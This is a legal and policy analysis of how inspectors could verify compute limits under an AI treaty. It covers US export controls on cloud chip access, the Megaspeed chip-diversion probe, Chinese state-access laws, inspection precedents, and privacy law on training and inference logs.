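BIS also carries out *end-use checks*, in which its officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The visits need the host government's cooperation, and some governments used to delay them indefinitely. Axelrod (2023), then in charge of export enforcement at the department, told Congress that under a policy adopted in October 2022 to prevent such delays, a government has 60 days to enable a check. After that, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After 60 more days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, and exports to it then require a license that BIS will probably refuse. Axelrod's deputy, Kurland (2024), testified that BIS put 63 parties on the Unverified List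 in 2023, including 31 in China that were listed because their checks had not been scheduled in time.

The policy pressures a government by punishing the company, even though the company may have wanted the inspectors to come. It is also slow by the standards of AI development. An inspection shows only what was there that day, and Tom's Hardware described smugglers who removed the processors from servers once inspectors had left.

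A company that rents chips through the cloud receives no goods, so an end-use check at its offices would find no chips to inspect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions, and it appears not to have issued a final version since.

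### The rule of November 2026

Since October 2023, companies have needed a license to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many in the industry thought Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim rule to stop this, effective three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit, which counts linked data centers as one, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power. That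 equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center starts using chips it already has to serve a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

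The most useful part for inspection is the suppliers' duty to obtain information about the checks a foreign data center makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American officials can then demand the supplier's records in the United States. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a supplier to the information, so it may still be hard to get.

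The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. When BIS reviews a license for one of these countries, it considers how well the government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could therefore deny new chips to a country's whole data center industry if the government refuses end-use checks. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, figures a treaty inspectorate would also want.

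The rule's legal basis is doubtful. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The agency's authority to license a shipment of chips is clearer than its authority to regulate what a foreign owner does with them years later. A company may have to risk a penalty to test that authority in court, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review.

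BIS also claims that the 2023 wording already covered a data center if a Chinese company was its main user, using more than half of its computing power. But guidance from May 2025 treated training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centers as a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That would have been an odd way to describe something already forbidden. Shortly before the new rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That matches the older test, but under the new one, a Chinese customer using 8% of the chips in a data center with 10,000 H100s would exceed the limit.

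### What investigators learned about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US officials suspected that some of the chips had ended up in China, partly because the company had imported more than its known data centers seemed able to hold. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

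The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes the official timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. By mid-November 2026 neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed.

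American investigators could find out fairly easily what Nvidia had sold, because Nvidia is an American company. With Singapore's help, they could also visit Megaspeed. But in November 2026, 17 months after the visit, the two governments were still trying to find out who had ultimately received the chips. Investigators may know more than they have said publicly.

Singapore could not determine on its own whether Megaspeed had diverted US chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) that some of the chips never entered the country, which limited what local investigators could do. Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 because customers were billed there, but physical deliveries there made up less than 1%, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use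 local ties*. Wong also said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it.

Singapore does not enforce America's export controls either, Wong said in The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, but the two governments were working out a way for the United States to do its own enforcement. Singapore's police and customs officers investigated whether Megaspeed and its managers had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, which could break Singaporean law. In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that one former executive had committed such an offence, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. In a separate case, three men faced fraud charges in 2025 over servers whose last known destination was Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in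 CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, which it could do without a foreign government's permission. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that a Republican senator demanded to know why the listing had taken so long. The listing can cut off the companies' supply of new chips, but it does not reveal where the chips they already have are. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, but a government would be unwise to rely on that count because the company under suspicion is paying for it.

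Location checks might have helped more. Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A reliable location record would show whether a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not whether someone in China was renting it.

### A cluster in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud provider owns 20,000 H100 chips in a data center in Abu Dhabi and rents them all to a developer in Singapore. Inspectors suspect that the developer is training a model above a treaty limit. Without a treaty, the powers over this site would be divided as follows.

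| Who | What they can order or allow | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Order an inspection under its own law; admit or turn away foreign inspectors | Read files if the keys are in Singapore |
| US government | Order the provider to produce records it controls; put conditions on chip licenses | Enter the building without the UAE's consent |
| Singapore government | Order the developer to produce logs and code; question its staff in Singapore | Enter the building or make the American provider open it |
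| Cloud provider | Show its chips, power readings and job records | Admit officials whom the UAE has refused; open the developer's encrypted files |
| Developer | Show its training logs and let inspectors test the model | Consent to a search of the building |

The UAE has the strongest position because it alone can refuse entry to everyone else. The United States could have made site visits a condition of the chip license, but its officials would still have no right to enter if they were refused. They could only punish the provider or withhold future chips, while the 20,000 already in Abu Dhabi kept running. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 15 days, long before the first 60-day deadline for an end-use check.

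A treaty should make the host state responsible for admitting inspectors, because no other government can do it. The UAE would declare the site, let inspectors in within hours and suspend any law that stopped companies from answering them. Consent given in advance has a good precedent. In 1987 Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit American missile bases on their territory, so that the United States could keep its promises under a treaty the five had not signed.

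The United States, as the owner's state, would have to require its cloud providers to report the chips they have in every country and to produce job records on request. If the UAE turned inspectors away, the United States would also have to stop supplying the site.

As the customer's state, Singapore would require the developer to declare the training run, hand over its logs and name its ultimate parent. If that parent were in China, China should have to impose the same requirements, because a developer can set up a subsidiary in Singapore far more easily than it can move its engineers there. The November rule also looks through subsidiaries to their parent companies.

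Because these duties overlap, governments could blame one another for failing to meet them. The treaty should therefore make each state responsible for its own duties, so that Singapore could not withhold the logs because the UAE had refused to admit inspectors. The overlap also gives inspectors three sets of figures to compare. If the United States reported 20,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, the UAE declared 15,000 and the developer admitted to using 10,000, inspectors could start by investigating the differences. If such a system had covered Megaspeed, investigators could have compared Nvidia's sales with Malaysian declarations without first guessing which country to ask.

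National security exclusions would need a similar rule. If the Pentagon used part of the Abu Dhabi hall, those chips should count toward the American cap on excluded computing power, not the UAE's. Otherwise a country could hide military computing by spreading it among its allies.

A host state might also stay outside the treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not supply certain chemicals to countries that have not joined, and an AI treaty could similarly bar members from supplying chips to non-members or letting their companies run large clusters there. That would work only if every country that makes advanced chips joined. For example, the United States can withhold Nvidia's chips from a Gulf data center, but it would need China's help to withhold Huawei's.

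## China's powers over its technology companies, 2015 to 2026

An AI treaty that covered Microsoft's data centers but not Alibaba's would be of little use to the United States. Chinese officials can already enter Alibaba's data centers. Laws passed since 2015 require Chinese companies to help the authorities, and officials can use these laws without a judge's approval. Foreign inspectors have no comparable rights.

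The three most important agencies are the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counterintelligence; and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, including public AI services.

The first law in the series, from July 2015, is translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). It mostly states principles, but it also requires organizations and citizens to give the security agencies the support they need. A counterterrorism law that December was more specific, requiring telecom and internet companies to help investigators with decryption. The American CLOUD Act does not clearly require this.

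### The intelligence law

The National Intelligence Law of June 2017 is the most disputed of these statutes. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work *yifa* (依法), "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 16 lets their officers, with their own agency's approval, enter restricted places, question people and read files. The law has no fine for simply declining to help, but anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution in serious cases.

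Many Western governments read Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as a power to compel almost anything. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes a duty on citizens to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies. The law does not define intelligence work, and no court reviews a request before a company has to answer it.

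Huawei has argued for a narrower reading. In 2018 it gave US regulators a declaration by two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who said that Chinese law did not let the authorities order a manufacturer to build secret access into its equipment. Defenders of this reading cite the words "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations.

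Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such limits mean little if a company cannot enforce them against the state. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that critics read too much into Article 7. He has also argued that its wording matters less than they think, because the authorities have other ways to get a company's cooperation.

Chinese companies sometimes resist. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But that was a commercial dispute with a financial regulator, and the government forced Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group to restructure soon afterwards. Huawei's lawyers probably interpret the text more accurately than Clarke does, but a company that relied on their interpretation would probably be treated as Clarke describes.

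The dispute matters more for Chinese inspectors abroad than for inspections inside China, where other laws give officials clearer powers. Article 7 covers every Chinese citizen, so an American developer would worry that a Chinese member of an inspection team could be told to pass on what they had learned. A promise of secrecy to the inspectorate would not remove the inspector's duty under Chinese law.

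### Inspections under the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies to "network operators", a term that covers the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them. In a rented data hall, the cloud provider and the developer would probably both qualify.

Article 30 requires operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Article 51 requires operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the CAC and other departments. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months, which could preserve some evidence of a training run.

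Under rules the police ministry issued in 2018, at least two officers must show identification and a written notice from a police authority at the county level or higher before inspecting a company. They can then enter its offices and machine rooms, copy records, and ask managers to explain what they find. The rules explicitly cover data centers. The notice resembles an American administrative warrant, except that the police issue it themselves.

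If a company refuses, it first receives an order to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, the 2016 text reproduced by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese center for trade security, sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000). Managers can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026, raised many of the law's other fines and widened its reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The top fine for the most damaging security failures is now 10 million yuan. The amending decision did not list the fine for refusing an inspection, so that fine appears to be unchanged.

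Such a fine would matter little to a large developer, but the case of Didi, China's main ride-hailing company, suggests that companies risk far more than the formal penalty. Didi listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a security review, and it soon had the company's app removed from Chinese app stores. On July 16, officials from seven agencies, including the police and state security, moved into Didi's offices. A year later, after Didi had withdrawn its shares from New York, the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violating data laws and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each.

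A Chinese company, like a European one, can challenge a fine in court after it is imposed. But a lawsuit does not normally suspend the penalty, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. Suing the Cyberspace Administration of China would be risky for a company whose app was still off the market.

The law also requires officials to protect trade secrets, under Article 47. Article 32 allows cyberspace officials to use what they collect under the law only to protect cybersecurity. If the CAC copied a developer's training logs under the law, it would need another legal basis to use them to check compliance with a treaty.

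### Data, espionage and AI models

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows the police and state security to obtain data for national security or criminal investigations. Under Article 35, they must first complete "strict approval formalities", and companies and individuals "shall cooperate" (National People's Congress English text). The law does not describe the formalities or give the company a hearing. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

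Under the revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, the head of a state security office at city level or above can authorize officers to read and take documents and data, or to examine a company's electronic equipment and software. Officers may take only what the counterespionage task requires. Organizations must "duly support and assist" this work, according to the translation in LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)*. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) shows that internet service providers have a separate duty to give "necessary support and assistance" in espionage investigations. A company that withholds data faces fines under the Data Security Law, and anyone who deliberately obstructs officers can be detained for up to ten days.

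None of these laws was written for AI models. The CAC and six other agencies partly filled that gap with interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Providers must cooperate with inspections and give inspectors the technical help and data they need. They must also explain their "training data sources, scale, types, annotation rules, and algorithm mechanisms", according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

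Officials have used this authority in person. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China had come to the company's office and audited its model in a conference room. The tests mostly covered political content, but officials who can make a developer run its model for a censorship test can also make it run the model for a test of whether it helps people build weapons.

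The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and development that has not reached the public. A developer that trained a very large model and kept it for internal use would not have to give the CAC any explanation under them. This is the most important kind of training run for an AI treaty to check, and officials would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law to inspect it.

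| Law | Who can demand access or help | Approval | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Intelligence agencies | The agency itself, for entry and files | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2026) | CAC, police, state security and other regulators | A police notice, for police inspections | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security | "Strict approval formalities" | Up to 500,000 yuan |
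| Counter-Espionage Law (2023) | State security | Head of a city-level office or higher | Up to 500,000 yuan for withholding data; up to ten days' detention for obstruction |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | CAC and other regulators | None specified | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law both leave decisions about access to military computing to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The CAC might therefore be unable to tell a treaty body what a military data center was doing, even if it wanted to.

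### Data for foreign inspectors

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to an "overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. An earlier law already blocked unapproved help with foreign criminal cases. The Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) explains that Article 36 covers every kind of foreign judicial or law enforcement agency. The final text also dropped wording that had limited the ban to cases where the agency asked for the data, so the ban also applies to data a company volunteers.

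The fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, it can reach 5 million yuan and the company can also lose its business license. That maximum is ten times the same law's maximum fine for refusing the Chinese police. Approval is hard to plan for because the law does not say which authority gives it, as the American law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out.

Read literally, this probably would not cover an international AI inspectorate. The Chinese text uses *waiguo* (外国), "of a foreign country", and a body that China had helped to create and fund would not belong to a foreign country. It would also not be a court or a police force. American inspectors sent to China under the draft superintelligence treaty would fit the wording much better.

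A Chinese developer would be unwise to rely on that distinction, because the authorities decide what the ban covers and the company faces the penalty if it guesses wrong. The ban depends on who receives the data, not where they receive it, so it could apply to an inspector reading logs on a screen in Beijing. Even if Article 36 did not apply, sending "important data" abroad can require a security assessment, and the state secrets law covers anything the government has classified.

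Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so an AI treaty could remove the obstacle to disclosure, as it could with Europe's blocking laws. A Chinese statute could then approve the disclosures in advance, which would be much safer for developers than a separate application for each inspection visit.

The statute would also have to protect the inspectors. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data relating to "national security and interests", which could cover most of an AI inspector's notes. Chinese authorities have already acted against private investigators. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on companies, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined Mintz about $1.5 million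 for conducting surveys without permission.

### When China has let inspectors in

China has admitted international chemical inspectors for almost three decades. It adopted its Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals in December 1995, nearly three years before Congress passed the American statute, and became an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The regulations sort chemicals into four classes that broadly follow the treaty's categories. Companies must report the controlled chemicals they make and use to the industry authorities and accept their inspections. The national authority, an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, works through provincial offices and prepares plants for international inspections.

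OPCW inspectors have made several hundred visits to China, some of them to chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there during the Second World War rather than to industrial plants. China has one of the world's largest numbers of declared plants, and their managers cannot make inspectors wait for a warrant.

Despite the visits, the US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance with the convention, partly because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses.

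China has long been wary of inspections based on accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi officials and American advisers searched its containers and found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologize. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask that an AI treaty penalize false accusations or have a neutral country lead searches.

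The best precedent for access to company records is the US inspection of audit firms in China. American law requires a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade, citing secrecy and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress threatened to end trading in the shares of Chinese companies whose auditors could not be inspected, and in August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement. The board chose which audits to examine, and more than 30 of its staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the files and interviewing auditors. Chinese officials took part, and inspectors could read some personal data but not copy it. That December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

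Article 36 was in force throughout, but the inspections went ahead because Beijing had decided to allow them. Beijing made that decision when Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors. An AI treaty would need a similar consequence for refusal, such as the loss of advanced chips.

An international team with no right to the records may see only what its hosts choose to show. In early 2021, experts convened by the World Health Organization went to Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said the team asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received a summary.

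### A rented hall in Inner Mongolia

If a treaty body suspected that a Chinese developer had trained a model above the limit in a rented hall in Ulanqab, a data center hub in Inner Mongolia, the police could be inside the same day. They could copy the cloud provider's job records, call in the developer's engineers to explain the training logs, and order both companies to keep quiet about the visit. If the hall were in Virginia, American officials might still be drafting an affidavit at that point.

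The treaty body's own inspectors could enter only if Beijing let them. If it did, they might get in faster than they would in the United States, because neither the developer nor the cloud provider could insist on a warrant. But the Chinese government can get into any data center within a day, so officials could have the developer stop the training run or move it to a military site before the inspectors arrived. An engineer who contradicted the official account could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

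A report from the Chinese authorities would therefore do little to reassure other governments, just as cleared American inspectors would do little to reassure China. The treaty body would need readings that did not pass through Chinese officials, such as those from its own sealed power meters.

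## User data in training and inference logs, 2018 to 2026

Unlike power meter readings, an AI company's logs can contain personal data, such as a user's medical questions, an engineer's email address or a stranger's old forum posts. Privacy law protects those people regardless of what the company agrees to. It would be a serious obstacle to inspectors who wanted to read conversations, but a much smaller one to inspectors checking a limit on training, because nearly all the fields they need describe machines.

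### What the logs hold

An inspector can calculate the total computing used from a cloud provider's job records. The records identify people in only a few places, such as the username and internet (IP) address of the engineer who started the job. Engineers also name their own jobs, and a name like "maria-test-3" probably identifies a person.

At each step of a training run, the developer's log records the model's error, the amount of text processed and the location of the latest copy of the weights. The training text is usually stored separately and contains a lot of personal data, because developers collect much of it from public web pages. Some of that data can end up in the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since someone may be able to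 extract the data from it.

Inference logs hold the most sensitive user data. An entry typically records the account, the time, the model version and the length of the question and answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). It often includes the text as well. Removing the account name may not make the text anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people who shared her surname. Chatbot users disclose much more in their conversations than AOL users did in their searches.

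### What the GDPR would allow

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. It binds foreign developers that offer services to people in the EU, so it protects a Parisian's conversations even when they are stored on a server in Virginia. It does not protect information about companies, or totals that nobody can trace to a person.

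A company needs a legal ground to disclose personal data. Consent would be unworkable for an inspection, because millions of users would have to agree and any of them could later withdraw. The company's legitimate interests would probably not be a valid ground either, because helping treaty inspectors seems unrelated to its business. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice said for this reason that a private company could not, in principle, rely on an interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime.

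The best ground is a legal obligation, which must come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American statute implementing the treaty would not count. The treaty alone might not be enough either, because its duties would fall on governments. Cloud providers have a further reason to want a European statute, since they may depart from their customers' instructions on handling personal data only when EU or member state law requires it.

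Even with a statute, the company could disclose only what the inspection needs, under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*. If inspectors can measure a training run without knowing which engineer started it, the company should withhold the engineer's name or replace it with a code. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone, though it remains personal data for the company that holds the key.

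The GDPR has stricter rules for *special categories* of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In the Meta case, the court said that if a company collects a mixed set of data that it cannot separate, one sensitive item brings the whole set under these rules. Any large batch of chatbot conversations will contain sensitive data, such as someone's diagnosis. The law allows an exception for substantial public interest, but the use must be proportionate, and reading conversations to check how much computing a training run used would not be.

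The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to foreign countries, so the restriction would cover an international inspectorate. As regulators interpret it, even an inspector who only read a log on a screen in Frankfurt could be receiving a transfer, as with China's ban. The European Commission can approve transfers to an organisation whose privacy rules are good enough, and first did so in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation. Without that approval, the EU and the inspectorate could sign a binding agreement with safeguards. As a last resort, a company can sometimes rely on important reasons of public interest, but regulators say this should not become routine.

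An AI treaty could include the agreement on transfers, which would also satisfy the GDPR's Article 48 on foreign demands for data. The treaty would still have to respect fundamental rights. In 2017 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data, partly because the draft allowed transfers of sensitive data without a solid enough justification. International organisations are also usually immune from lawsuits, so a European whose data leaked might have nobody to sue. The treaty would need an independent body to hear such complaints.

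A short EU statute could require developers and cloud providers to disclose a fixed list of data fields for checking compliance with the training limit. It would name the inspectorate as a recipient, set a date for deletion and forbid the police to use the records for any other purpose. Under a vague duty to "cooperate", each company would have to guess which disclosures were necessary and would face a large fine if it guessed wrong.

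China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has comparable limits. A company may use personal information to carry out a legal duty, but it must collect no more than its purpose requires and must protect sensitive information, such as medical and financial records, more strictly. Many transfers abroad need a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, though a treaty may set other conditions. The law also repeats the ban on giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement agencies without approval. It gives state agencies broad power to collect data for their official duties, so it would restrict foreign inspectors much more than the Chinese police.

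### Customers' rights in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Companies can invoke the Fourth Amendment against searches of their own premises and records, but it is harder for their customers to do so. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). On that reasoning, anyone who types a question into a chatbot has voluntarily given it to the developer and has no Fourth Amendment claim if the government reads it.

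The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter nearby. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers, and that Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, because people can hardly live without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and left the rule on bank records in place.

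The US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. After an armed robber took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, police got a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to search its records for every phone within 150 meters of the building around that time. Google first gave police data without names for 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

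The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She wrote that a search still counts as one when it finds very little, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She compared the location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment.

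The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the warrant's later stages were invalid because it let the police choose whose data to pursue. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. An AI inspection order should avoid this problem by stating when inspectors may move from totals to records about named people.

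In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal court ruling on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. *Chatrie* makes protection much more likely, since a conversation with a chatbot is at least as private as a calendar. The lawyer Fallon cites a contrary 2025 case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. But *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with Kagan's.

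If conversations are protected, taking a sample of 1,000 would be a search, just as taking 20 million would. But a court would probably treat job records, such as the number of chips a company rented, like bank records, because they reveal little about anyone's private life.

The Stored Communications Act protects customers even where the Fourth Amendment does not. The government can get basic customer details, such as names, payment details and session times, with a subpoena. It generally needs a court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation to get other customer records, and usually needs a warrant to get the contents of communications. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2025 warrant that required OpenAI to identify a suspect from two of his prompts.

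A routine treaty inspection involves no criminal investigation, so inspectors might be unable to get detailed job records for a particular customer. The Act also generally stops a provider from volunteering customer records to an American government agency, but lets it give records other than contents to anyone else. A cloud provider could therefore show its job records to a foreign inspector but not to the Commerce Department official escorting the inspector. Congress would need to write an exception that covered both.

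### Are encrypted workloads off limits?

Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, thinks that making cloud providers open customers' encrypted data may be an unconstitutional search, because encryption works like a lock on a briefcase and makes the customer's expectation of privacy reasonable. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code, which the Fourth Amendment had never protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since begun to treat digital data differently from physical objects. Lu would apply the third-party doctrine to usage totals, which resemble dialed phone numbers, but not to the contents of files.

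*Chatrie* strengthens the last step of Lu's argument, because the majority counted documents on a company's server as the user's own. The rest of Lu's conclusion needs qualifying. Opening the files would probably be a search, but the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and an administrative warrant can make a regulatory search reasonable. A law that made providers look through every customer's files for suspicious training runs, with no judge involved, would be very hard to defend. A warrant for one developer's training log from April to June would be much easier to defend.

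The majority's reasons also apply better to people than to companies. Phone records can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or a political rally, while a training log mostly shows how a product was made. Gorsuch's approach might suit a developer better, because a developer's encrypted files look a lot like "papers" whether or not they reveal anything intimate.

Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that opens encrypted files would be compelled speech, because the code would contradict their privacy promises to customers. No court has settled this question. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass the security of an iPhone used by a gunman, but the FBI got into the phone another way. Treaty inspectors can avoid the question by asking the developer, which has the keys, to open its own logs.

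### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in an American court in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein heard OpenAI's objection in June and left the order in place. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

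The next dispute was over how many conversations the plaintiffs could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The National Law Review (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, but then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

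OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. Wang thought the unrelated conversations could still matter to OpenAI's defense that it made fair use of the articles. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied her on privacy: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the plaintiffs could do with the logs.

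Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied. OpenAI says its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

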